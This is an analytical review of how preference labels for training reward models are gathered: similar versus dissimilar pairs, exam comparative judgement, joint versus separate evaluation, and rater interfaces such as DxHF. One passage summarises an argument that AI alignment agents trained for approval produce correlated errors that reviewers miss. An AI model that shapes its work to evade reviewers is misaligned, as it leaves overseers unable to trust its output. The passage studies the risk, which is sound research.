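Zhang and colleagues reused the labels that came with each dataset, so no rater labelled a pair because the method had selected it. On SHP2, those labels come from votes on separate comments, which don't show that anyone compared the two. Before selecting pairs, the researchers also removed every SHP2 pair in which the preferred comment's score was less than 1.5 times the other's. This excluded many near-ties, although a score of 3 against 2 would still pass. Guessing between near-equal responses is therefore a weaker explanation for the hard pairs' poor results on SHP2. The models may have learned less from similar pairs for reasons unrelated to raters.

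Zhang and colleagues checked the labels in HH-RLHF by having GPT-4, a language model, relabel 200 random pairs from the hard half, 200 from the easy half and 200 from the whole dataset. GPT-4 matched the original label most often on the easy pairs and least often on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that the hard half contains more wrong labels.

GPT-4 is not an answer key, however. If the original label is right with probability p, GPT-4 is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

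P(same label) = p × q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the original labels are right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair, and GPT-4 is right on 90% of the easy pairs but only 70% of the hard ones, the two will agree on 74% of the easy pairs and 62% of the hard ones. Agreement falls by 12 points even though the human labels are equally accurate on both. GPT-4 may well be less accurate on similar responses for the same reasons that people are, but then the test measures GPT-4's accuracy as much as the raters'.

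People and GPT-4 could also agree because they reward the same irrelevant features, and responses that differ widely differ in more of these. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a statistical model to 291 clear preferences to see which features predicted people's choices. Extra headings (0.646) and greater length (0.571) had the largest weights, ahead of how relevant the user's stored memories were to the question (0.386). Headings and length can accompany real quality, so these weights don't prove that people chose badly. But if a rater and GPT-4 both pick the longer, tidier response, they will agree whether or not it is correct. They can't choose this way between the faulty train answer and a near-copy of it, because the two have similar length and headings.

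### Whether the trained models were better

If dissimilar pairs have better labels, models trained on them should write better responses. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 prompts from each part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response.

| Win rate against the model before DPO | Easy | Random | Hard |
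|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: Phi-1.5 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| Harmlessness: Pythia | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| Harmlessness: Llama 2 | 72% | 67% | 66% |
| Helpfulness: Phi-1.5 | 76% | 71% | 72% |
| Helpfulness: Pythia | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Helpfulness: Llama 2 | 80% | 76% | 78% |

Easy pairs gave the highest win rate in every row, but the differences are small for a test with 100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues report standard errors of 0.042 to 0.045 and a 90% margin of error of 0.0074. The margin should be 1.645 times the standard error, or about 0.07, so the printed figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point. The gaps between easy and hard pairs are 2 to 6 percentage points, smaller than the corrected margin of about 7 points on each win rate, so no single row is enough to show that easy pairs do better.

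Easy pairs did better than hard pairs in all six rows, which is some evidence in their favor. If the two kinds were equally good and the rows were independent, this would happen by luck only once in 64 tries. The rows aren't fully independent, because models in the same part of the test trained on overlapping data and came from the same small study, so the evidence is weaker than that calculation implies.

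These win rates give less support to the claim that hard pairs do harm. Models trained on hard pairs beat those trained on random pairs in three of the six rows and lost in the other three. On SHP2, the researchers report that the model trained on centroid pairs won most often, but that the one trained on easy pairs lost most often. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may judge differently from people and that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

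### Exam scripts and the distance between them

Examiners do a similar task in comparative judgement, where they look at two pieces of student work and decide which is better. Researchers can then check how often the examiners are right when the pieces are close in quality and when they are far apart.

Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, erased the marks from physics and history scripts for A-levels, exams that British students usually take at 18. They then gave experienced examiners pairs of scripts that were between 2 and 16 marks apart and asked them to choose the better script without marking either again. No examiner saw the same script twice, so memories of a script from an earlier comparison could not influence a later one.

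In physics, examiners chose the script with the higher original mark in 77.8% of 450 comparisons. Their accuracy mostly rose with the gap in marks between the scripts, reaching 80% at six marks, although a wider gap helped much less when they did not feel confident. The history examiners were right in 66.1% of 413 comparisons, but their accuracy did not rise consistently with the gap. It rose from 44% at two marks to 75% at four, then gradually fell to 60% at twelve before rising to 86% at sixteen. The last two figures come from at most 25 comparisons each, so chance could explain part of this variation.

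Gill and Bramley found the history result hard to explain, but suspected that unreliable marking played a part. Two examiners often give the same essay different marks, so the script with the lower mark may sometimes have been the better one. Many long model responses are more like history essays than short physics answers, so they raise the same difficulty. A wider gap in quality should make labels more accurate, but a developer who doesn't know the true quality of two responses can't be sure how wide the gap is.

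The history exam also let candidates choose their questions, so some pairs of scripts were on the same question and others were not. Gill and Bramley found no evidence that examiners' accuracy differed between the two kinds of pair. This is a crude test of similarity, because two essays on the same question can have little in common, but it separates content from the difference in marks. If dissimilar content helped by itself, examiners might have judged pairs on different questions more accurately.

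More recent figures cover far more comparisons, but without independent marks to check them against. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes the company's assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 British secondary schools, judged by both teachers and AI. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. In half of the 22,913 disagreements, the two pieces were no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700. In only 324 were they more than 80 points apart.

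Turning these counts into rates also requires the number of pairs at each distance. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* gives the scale's standard deviation as about 40 points. If scores follow a bell curve with that spread and the company paired the pieces at random, the rates are roughly as follows.

| Distance between the two scores | Estimated share of all pairs | Estimated disagreement |
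|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 points | 21% | 41% |
| 15 to 45 points | 36% | 19% |
| 45 to 80 points | 27% | 5% |
| More than 80 points | 16% | 1.5% |

On the closest pairs, then, teachers and AI judges would agree only slightly more often than by chance. The true rates will differ if the company matched pieces by age or ability. Agreement with an AI score also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both could be wrong. Even so, a drop from 41% to 1.5% is too large to be explained by modest errors in these assumptions.

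### When raters know that a pair is hard

Judges often have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. When the physics examiners in Gill and Bramley felt very confident about which script was better, they were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.6% when they were not confident. For the history examiners, the figures were 74.6% and 48.0%.

*The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (2017) found something similar with school students' essays and visual art. Judges rated the difficulty of each comparison on a seven-point scale after making it. About a fifth of their decisions went against the final ranking, and judges rated these harder than decisions that matched it, by 0.40 to 0.63 standard deviations for pairs an average distance apart. Judges found decisions that matched the ranking easier when the two pieces were further apart, but distance had no reliable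 effect on how hard they found decisions that went against it.

The researchers built that ranking from the judges' own decisions, so it can't serve as an independent check on the judges' accuracy. Pieces that divide the judges end up close together in the ranking, which makes accuracy rise with distance almost automatically. The difficulty ratings are more useful, because they suggest that developers could ask raters how hard each comparison was and treat labels from the hardest ones with more caution.

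"Similarity" in this field tends to mean closeness in quality. *Digging into the task difficulty of comparative judgement*, the summary of a 2021–2022 research project, says the evidence "univocally" shows that similarity hinders judges. The project also aimed to investigate low alignability, where judges struggle to match the features of one piece to those of the other. Two essays with very different structures could therefore be easy to judge because one is much better, but hard to compare point by point.

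### Whether raters repeat their choices

Raters who guess should often contradict themselves when they see the same pair again. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones, which partly fits this prediction.

The first group had only 46 comparisons and the second had 29, so the 15-point difference between their repeat rates has a 90% margin of error of about 18 points, even if the comparisons are treated as independent. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a rater who moved from "slightly better" to a tie had not chosen the same response again, so some of the inconsistency may reflect small changes of mind rather than reversals.

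The retest gives less support to dissimilar pairs than to strong preferences. A language model had already picked out the pairs with the most substantial differences, yet participants still failed to repeat almost a third of their choices. Of the 821 judgements the researchers kept from the main study, 148 (18%) were ties. Ties were about equally common whether the model was told to use the person's memories sparingly (16.1%) or aggressively (16.2%). One might expect more ties with sparing use, because it should have left the response closer to the one written without memories. However, the researchers did not measure how alike the responses were, and people may call two very different responses equal because each is better in its own way.

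### Discarding similar pairs in practice

Zhang and colleagues cite Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, as a precedent. They write that Meta filtered out similar samples in the later stages of training but published neither the technical details nor a rigorous analysis. The precedent is hard to evaluate without knowing what counted as similar. A developer could remove near-copies before labelling, or remove pairs that raters judged nearly equal. The second method might keep a pair of near-copies in which a single wrong sign makes one response clearly worse, which the first would remove.

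More recent projects have filtered pairs by their labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) built and tested its model of people's preferences on only the 291 pairs labelled "much better", because the retest had shown "slightly better" labels to be inconsistent. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which their raters disagreed too widely. Such filters can make the remaining labels more consistent, but the developer has already paid for the discarded ones. Selecting pairs by their text before labelling avoids that expense, though it risks discarding pairs like the faulty train answer and its near-copy, where a small difference in wording decides whether the answer is right.

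## The case for judging responses one at a time

Any pair makes the rater judge each response against the other. The faulty train answer looks short and tidy beside the answer that counts from hour to hour. It seems to differ only over a plus sign when shown with its near-copy, and it looks confirmed when the other answer also adds the stop. People who favour pointwise judgement therefore think that choosing different pairs only replaces one distortion with another. They would show each response alone and ask how good it is.

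### How a second option changes the judgement of the first

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend $10 to $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Students who saw only one dictionary would pay about $24 if it was the smaller one and $20 if it was the larger one. That $4 gap could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between seeing one dictionary and seeing both is much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

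Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When students see only one dictionary, they judge it by the condition of its cover. Seeing a second dictionary lets them compare the numbers of entries, which then start to affect their judgment. Hsee predicts that people will give more weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone when they see the options together (joint evaluation) than when they see only one (separate evaluation).

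If a missing scale causes the reversal, supplying one should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One player had better sound, with 0.003% distortion, but held only 5 discs. The other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. Some students also learned that distortion on the market ran from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices that students would pay:

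| What students saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, they valued the better sound more in either format.

A rater who sees only one response, with six sources, may not know whether six is thorough, but six looks thin beside a response with twelve. The rater then gives the number of sources more weight relative to flaws that were already obvious, such as ignoring part of the question. This improves the label if all twelve sources are useful, but draws the rater towards padding if half of them are irrelevant.

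Separate judgement can also go wrong. In experiments by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. The preference reversed when people saw the sets side by side. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, describe their replication of this work as mostly successful. A rater might similarly mark down a correct solution to a train problem because it includes a clumsy extra paragraph that a reader could skip.

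The two formats favour different attributes, so Hsee's experiments don't show that only comparison distorts judgement. People who judge one item at a time also need to know the range of possible values. In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on their score in an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam's range gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.13 and one with 1,400 points 5.84. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. Raters who score responses without a rubric or reference examples may bunch their scores in the same way.

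There is more direct evidence that comparison exaggerates some differences. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who see options together overestimate how differently those options will make them feel. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, with mixed results. People who compared selling 80 books with selling 160 overpredicted the effect on happiness, relative to people who considered one figure, but people did not overpredict it for outcomes that differed in kind. Predicting happiness is very different from judging a solution, but if this result carries over to ratings, a comparison would inflate differences of amount, such as length, more than the difference between adding the stop and subtracting it.

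### Errors that only one response contains

Suppose one response solves a train problem correctly but ends with "The train averaged 80 km/h", although the question gives no distance. The other response doesn't mention speed. A rater who compares the two responses on the journey, the stop and the answer will have nothing to compare with the invented speed, and may give it too little weight.

The test-score experiments that Gentner and Markman cite suggest that this tendency can be hard to correct. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, had people use such scores to predict which students would earn better college grades. Across five experiments, people gave extra weight to the test that the students had all taken, whether or not the scores had equal averages and spreads. Warning people against the bias did not reduce it,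 and neither did giving them the correct answers as feedback and paying them for accuracy.

Such a bias could reverse a label. Suppose a clearer layout adds 2 points to a response's score and an invented fact subtracts 3. When raters judge each response alone, one with both features scores 1 point below one with neither. If comparing responses halves the weight raters give to anything that only one response contains, the invented fact subtracts only 1.5 points, while the layout, which raters can compare directly, still adds 2. The response with the invented fact then wins by half a point.

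An important difference between test scores and responses is that a student without a score for, say, quantitative aptitude still has some level of it, which the judge doesn't know, whereas a response that doesn't mention speed has no missing claim for the rater to guess at. Some people may have given the unmatched scores less weight because they were unsure how to use them, and that reason wouldn't apply to an invented fact the rater can see. The experiments also measured how much weight people gave to information they had already read, but a rater who never reads the last sentence will miss the invented speed in either format.

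### When both answers are wrong

Pointwise judgement has its clearest advantage on the third train pair, where both responses wrongly add the stop and reach 2 h 55 min. The rater can prefer the first, prefer the second or call a tie, and would have the same three options if both answers were right. The developer therefore can't tell from the label whether both answers were right or both were wrong.

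The Bradley–Terry formula also can't capture that both answers are wrong, because it uses only the difference between their rewards. A reward model that gives the two wrong answers 10.5 and 10 predicts the label as well as one that gives them −9.5 and −10. Other labels can help if they compare one of these answers with a correct answer to the same question, but a dataset with one pair per prompt, such as HH-RLHF, has no such labels. If the rater prefers the shorter wrong answer, training raises its reward relative to the other, so the developer has paid for a label that teaches the reward model which wording of a mistake to prefer.

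How often this happens depends on how closely the errors in two responses go together. If each response is wrong with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e).

If 20% of responses are wrong and the errors are independent, both responses are wrong in 4% of pairs and exactly one is wrong in 32%. If the errors within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of pairs and exactly one is wrong in 16%. The correlation therefore triples the number of pairs in which both answers are wrong and halves the number in which the rater can choose a right answer over a wrong one.

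*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, examines a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making AI systems safe. It argues that because the agents may share weights, training data and training processes, their outputs, including their errors, may be more closely correlated than the work of different people. Ten papers that all rest on one mistaken assumption would then look like ten separate pieces of evidence. A rater could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by taking the second "2 h 55 min" as confirmation of the first.

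Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training a model for human approval discourages the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Both arguments are about research papers and safety assessments, and Bowkis and colleagues did not measure errors in response pairs. Two responses can also be wrong in different ways, and the rater may then notice a problem because the responses disagree. But the reasoning suggests that shared errors will be most common when both responses come from the same model, which is also the easiest way to get a similar pair.

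Judging responses one at a time lets a rater record that both are wrong, just as translators can mark errors in each version of a text. The rater still needs to know enough to recognise the errors. For example, a rater who wrongly believes that stops count as extra moving time will accept an answer of 2 h 55 min in both responses.

### When the same people score and compare

Scores and preferences can measure different things, so a rater may give one response a higher score but prefer the other in a comparison. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to judge ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. When people compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

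Model responses can produce the same kind of conflict. In *Peering through Preferences* (2024), Bansal, Dang and Grover reported an early case in which ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial fraction of items even when the same people supplied both (cited in Zhao, Lin and colleagues, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 2026).

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, looked at the conflict in more detail. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with two people judging each pair. Each person scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, in a separate session with the order reshuffled, compared the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences by counting the higher-scored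 response in each pair as the preferred one.

| Agreement between two raters | Preferences worked out from scores | Direct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice, counting a tie as a choice | 54% | 59% |
| No opposite choices | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format was clearly more consistent. Direct comparison produced more identical choices but also more opposite ones. The pairs with large disagreements in one format overlapped by only about a quarter with those in the other, so few pairs were hard to judge in both.

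Individual raters were not very consistent across formats either. A rater's scores and direct preferences agreed in 60% of cases. In 12% they favored opposite responses, and in the other 28% one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things.

The 60% figure needs a baseline, because people also change their minds when the format stays the same, as the 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. That study used different participants, responses and answer options, so subtracting one figure from the other could mislead. But much of the inconsistency that Dsouza and Kovatchev found could be ordinary unreliability. A study that repeated each format as well as switching between them could separate this from the effect of changing format.

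The researchers also had language models label the data, and the models tended to agree with one another more than the human raters did. Dsouza and Kovatchev think this may reflect a shared bias and a lack of diversity among models, which Bowkis and colleagues also worry about in AI-written research. The models' agreement is not evidence about how people judge.

### What comparison does better

Defenders of side-by-side judgement reply that scores have a distortion of their own. One rater's 4 may be another's 3. Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus the rater's personal leniency, which has a standard deviation of b between raters, plus a random error with a standard deviation of s. The variance of the noise in the difference between two scores is then

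- 2b² + 2s² if a different rater scores each response;
- 2s² if one rater scores both, because the leniency cancels out.

If a direct comparison has a single error with standard deviation c, it is more accurate than having one rater score both responses whenever c² is less than 2s². Suppose the quality gap, b, s and c are all 1. Two separate raters then order the responses correctly 69% of the time, one rater who scores both does so 76% of the time, and one who compares them directly does so 84% of the time. If comparing is harder and c rises to 2, the accuracy of direct comparison falls to 69%, and having one rater score both is better. The calculation treats all errors as random, so it leaves out any consistent bias towards length or layout.

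Zhao and colleagues tested both scoring and pairwise comparison on Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of each type, with ties allowed. The researchers then derived one ranking from each expert's comparisons and another from the expert's scores.

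Experts' rankings came closer to the group's consensus when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Individual experts' Spearman correlations with the consensus (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 with comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 with scores. Consistent with the reply, experts also differed in leniency. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. They differed this much even though they had reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time. A scale removed Hsee's reversal with the CD players, but here it did not make scores as consistent as comparisons.

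Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from the number of judgements. For each quality, an expert scored a painting once but saw it in about 24 comparisons, so the ranking from comparisons averaged over many more judgements. When Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs, the experts agreed modestly more in their comparisons (Fleiss' kappa of 0.373) than in their converted scores (0.306). The experts had also seen every painting before they started comparing, and the researchers acknowledge that this familiarity may have helped. Comparing took about 108 hours of expert time in total, and scoring took about 7.

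The paintings also had no answer key, so a ranking close to the consensus was not necessarily accurate. They contained no errors comparable to a wrong sign in an equation for an expert to find.

The benefit of comparing was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour. This fits Hsee's account, since a second painting should help most when an expert has no firm standard for judging the first. Raters judging the tone of a condolence letter are in a similar position. Raters who can work out that the train moved for 2 h 15 min already have a standard. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results, which come from model responses, give no reason to expect that comparing would make these raters more consistent.

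### A check on each response before the comparison

A rater can look at one response and record whether it is acceptable, do the same for the other, and then compare the two, much as the experts did in *Multimodal RewardBench*. If both train answers add the stop, the rater fails both, and the developer can drop the pair or keep the responses as examples of failure. If only one answer passes, correctness decides the label. If both pass, the rater can choose between them on clarity or style without rewarding an error that they have caught.

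Simply pooling the two kinds of label seems to achieve little. When Dsouza and Kovatchev treated scores and preferences as four votes on each pair, Krippendorff's alpha moved only from 0.44 to 0.45. Zhao and colleagues gave each kind a separate job. Comparisons set the order of the paintings, and scores on which the experts largely agreed fixed the level. If q is a painting's position according to the comparisons, its final score is

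1 + 4σ(aq + b),

where a and b come from the paintings with agreed scores (this b has nothing to do with leniency). That supplies what the Bradley–Terry formula lacks, a way to tell two good items from two bad ones. When the researchers ranked the paintings with two different statistical methods, the average difference between the resulting scores was 0.157 points with the agreed scores as a guide and 0.282 without them. But if five raters all accept 2 h 55 min, they will fix the level in the wrong place.

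Adding scores to the comparisons increased the experts' work by only about 6%, because each painting appeared in many pairs. When each response appears in just one pair, every comparison needs two new checks. The second check also isn't fully separate from the first, because people who judge options one after another may remember the first and compare anyway, as Hsee and colleagues point out. A developer can weaken this effect by mixing in responses to other prompts, as long as the rater finishes all the checks before seeing any of the pairs.

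## The case for helping raters line up two responses

A developer could change how the screen presents two responses instead of choosing a different pair, which would change what the rater has to judge. If software matched the steps of the faulty train answer to those of the answer that counts from hour to hour, the pair might become almost as easy to compare as two near-copies.

According to structure-mapping theory, people find differences by matching parts. If similar pairs help because their parts are easy to match, other ways of making parts easy to match should help too, so the responses may not need to be similar. Gentner and Gunn's participants listed more differences between the same two items when they had first named something the items had in common. An interface could point out such commonalities in any pair, including pairs developers have already collected. Raters could then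 compare responses that differ widely in quality and still see where the differences lie.

### How DxHF splits and links responses

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, describe an interface that does this matching for raters. It works in three steps:

1. Software cuts each response into sentences, and the language model GPT-4o splits each sentence into claims that carry one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who "has written and directed two short films" yields one claim about writing and another about directing.
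2. A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the user's question. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler text.
3. The software compares the claims' embeddings and links claims in the two responses that have similar meanings. Each link carries a keyword, written by GPT-4o, that sums up what the claims share.

The original responses stay on the screen. When a rater points at a claim, the interface highlights the passage it came from and any linked claims in the other response. Raters open this view with a button, so they can ignore it when a pair is easy.

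### Simulated raters

Before testing people, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate raters on 50 response pairs. It scored the helpfulness of either a whole response or each claim, from 0 to 1. The simulated rater then chose between the responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these scores in place of rewards. The difference in scores was multiplied by β, which sets how reliably the rater follows them. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) At β = 0 the choice is random, and at β = 10 the rater nearly always picks the higher-scored response. When β was below 2, every version that split the responses into claims did better than scoring them whole. Above 3, the benefit of splitting levelled off. The version that also used relevance and links was the most accurate throughout.

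The scoring method may explain much of these results. Shi and colleagues describe a response's score as the average over its claims, but their formula adds the claims' scores. Suppose A is 0.1 points more helpful than B. A simulated rater with β = 1 who scores whole responses will choose A 52% of the time. If each response has ten claims and A's are each 0.1 points better, the totals differ by 1 and the same rater will choose A 73% of the time. Splitting responses into claims would then make an unreliable rater look more accurate without giving them new information.

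The simulation of linking has a similar weakness. It adds the scores of linked claims to the total again, which gives those claims more weight but doesn't imitate a person looking from one claim to its partner.

### The study with 160 participants

The main experiment used 160 native English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each person judged five pairs with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the original labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary display (p = 0.03), or about one extra match per 20 judgements. Participants took an average of 18 seconds longer per judgement with DxHF. Some of the gain could come from that extra time, since nobody tested whether people would do as well if they spent longer on the ordinary display.

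Participants also rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Among the 138 who gave a rating below 5, the gain rose to 6.4 points (p = 0.006), which fits the idea that help matters most when people are unsure. However, some participants said DxHF made them more confident. If the display affects certainty, selecting people by their certainty makes the comparison less reliable.

All the pairs came from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Zhang and colleagues also used. Shi and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses had at least five sentences and their lengths differed by no more than 30 words. They also removed questions that required specialist knowledge, such as "How does a rock transform into a crystal?", which left ten pairs. With so few, a gain of 47 points on one pair and none on the other nine would produce the same average gain. The researchers did not vary how similar the responses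 were, so we can't tell from their results whether DxHF makes up for dissimilarity.

The original labels also record only which response earlier crowd workers preferred, and nobody verified that the preferred response was right. The rise in matches with these labels could therefore understate the gain in accuracy. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and the new raters' errors are unrelated to them, the observed rise corresponds to an increase in true accuracy from 69% to 77%. But if the new raters make the same mistakes as the earlier workers, DxHF could increase matches without improving accuracy. Shi and colleagues report that DxHF brought people's choices closer to the consensus, which is consistent with either explanation. A shared preference for longer answers probably explains little of the rise, because the responses were of similar length.

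### Testing the links separately

If raters fail because they can't match the parts of two texts, the links should be the most useful feature. Shi and colleagues tested this with another 36 participants, who judged three pairs with each of three versions of the interface. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Version of DxHF | Choices that matched the original label | Mean usefulness rating, out of 5 |
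|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72 of 108 (66.7%) | 4.31 |
| Without links | 71 of 108 (65.7%) | 3.94 |
| Without fading | 68 of 108 (63.0%) | 3.81 |

Removing the links reduced the number of matches by one, and removing the fading reduced it by four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report a significance test only for the usefulness ratings. People found the complete version more useful, but the experiment gives almost no evidence that links made their choices more accurate. All three versions also split the responses into claims, so a version that linked passages in the original text without splitting it would better test whether matching helps by itself.

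### When every claim is true

Splitting a response into separate claims can hide an error in how those claims relate to each other. The table shows how the faulty train answer and its near-copy might look when split this way.

| Faulty answer | Near-copy | True on their own? |
|---|---|---|
| From 14:10 to 16:45 is 2 h 35 min. | From 14:10 to 16:45 is 2 h 35 min. | Both true |
| The stop took 20 min. | The stop took 20 min. | Both true |
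| 2 h 35 min + 20 min = 2 h 55 min. | 2 h 35 min − 20 min = 2 h 15 min. | Both true |

A rater who checks the claims one by one will find nothing wrong. The error is using the sum to answer a question about moving time, and no claim states that step. Links could still help, because they would put the addition next to the subtraction and prompt the rater to ask which one answers the question. The two main features of DxHF may therefore have opposite effects here, with splitting hiding the error and linking exposing it.

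The splitting can also remove words that connect ideas. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o include a sample sentence that begins "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention", but none of the claims in the sample answer keeps "That's why". A rater who reads only the claims can't judge whether the reason supports the conclusion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF does not suit judgements of coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that people might not read the text as a whole, and that analysis alone could then mislead them.

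Software that checks claims separately has this weakness. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model retell the events in a different order. In one original summary, a man's violence comes before a break-up and the woman's outing with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, which suggests that it provoked the violence, although each event happened.

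The researchers then measured how often automatic evaluators gave a true summary a higher score than an altered one. Guessing would give 50%. A method that used GPT-4o mini to check individual facts reached 50.5%, while the same model reached 64.2% when it judged whole summaries. When most of the events were out of order, the figures were 50.9% and 68.8%. People may be better than software at remembering how claims fit together, particularly if the original text is still in view. Even so, the result shows that checking every claim can miss an error that is at least partly visible in the whole text.

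Zheng, Lapata and Pan also built an evaluator that checks the order of events as well as the individual facts. It outperformed existing methods that check only small units by more than 8%. An interface for raters could likewise list the connections between facts as claims to check. For example, a rater could reject "The stop adds to the moving time" as plainly false without comparing the two answers.

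### Highlighting differences between sentences

Another way to help raters is to leave sentences whole and highlight the words that differ. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* with a tool called MOCHA. People use it to train a program to sort sentences, for example by whether a restaurant review is about price or service. After someone labels "Breakfast was delicious", MOCHA might show "Breakfast was pretty cheap" for them to label next, with the unchanged words in grey and the new ones in black.

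MOCHA picks variations that the program would probably get wrong, which are sentences that fit the program's current rule for one label but that a language model would label differently. For example, if the program has learned that "good" means a review is about the product, "good but overpriced" is a useful test. The design draws on two psychological theories, variation theory, which holds that people learn a concept by seeing its important features change while the rest stays the same, and structure-mapping theory, which explains why MOCHA highlights the changes.

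Eighteen participants spent 25 minutes with each of three versions:

| Examples and display | Mean number of items labelled |
|---|---|
| Examples generated without variation theory, no highlighting | 70.8 |
| Examples based on variation theory, no highlighting | 69.7 |
| Examples based on variation theory, differences highlighted | 84.6 |

Changing the examples alone did not significantly affect how long people took to label a batch, but adding highlights made them significantly faster (p < 0.0001). This is the most direct support for the view that presentation matters more than selection, because the study changed them one at a time. People also felt they learned more about the data with the highlights, although their ratings of mental effort did not change significantly.

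The study measured speed and opinions but not whether the labels were right. Participants could define the categories themselves, so there was no independent answer key. The highlighting also depended on the choice of examples, because the software greys out words that two sentences share. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not test highlights on examples generated without variation theory. The results support combining similar examples with highlighting, but they don't show that highlighting can replace similarity.

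*What's the Difference?* (2025) tested whether fifty people could find a particular difference between two groups of ten short texts from a language model. More of them found it when the researchers showed them a pattern of words that captured it. Without the pattern, people struggled to tell a systematic difference from random variation. However, the researchers already knew which difference mattered when they provided the pattern, whereas software that compares two new responses has to highlight every difference or guess which ones are important.

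### Matching by wording, meaning or role

A tool that works for any pair must recognise parts that serve the same purpose in different words. MOCHA finds the smallest set of word insertions and deletions that turns one sentence into another. This method would isolate the plus and minus signs in the near-copy pair but mark almost all of the hour-by-hour answer as different.

*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents Positional Diction Clustering, a method that groups whole sentences from different responses if they share enough words and appear at similar points in the text. The interface can highlight each group in its own colour, or list the matching sentences together and turn repeated words grey. Other views highlight long passages that several responses share, or the five most distinctive words in each response.

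Gero and colleagues gave 24 graduate students two kinds of task. In one, students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. In the other, they had ten minutes to list differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. The measures included time, ratings and the number of differences students listed. The researchers report that the features helped with a range of tasks and made some manageable that participants had previously thought too difficult. A long list of differences doesn't show that a student could tell which response was correct, but listing differences resembles the word-pair experiments more closely than preference labelling does.

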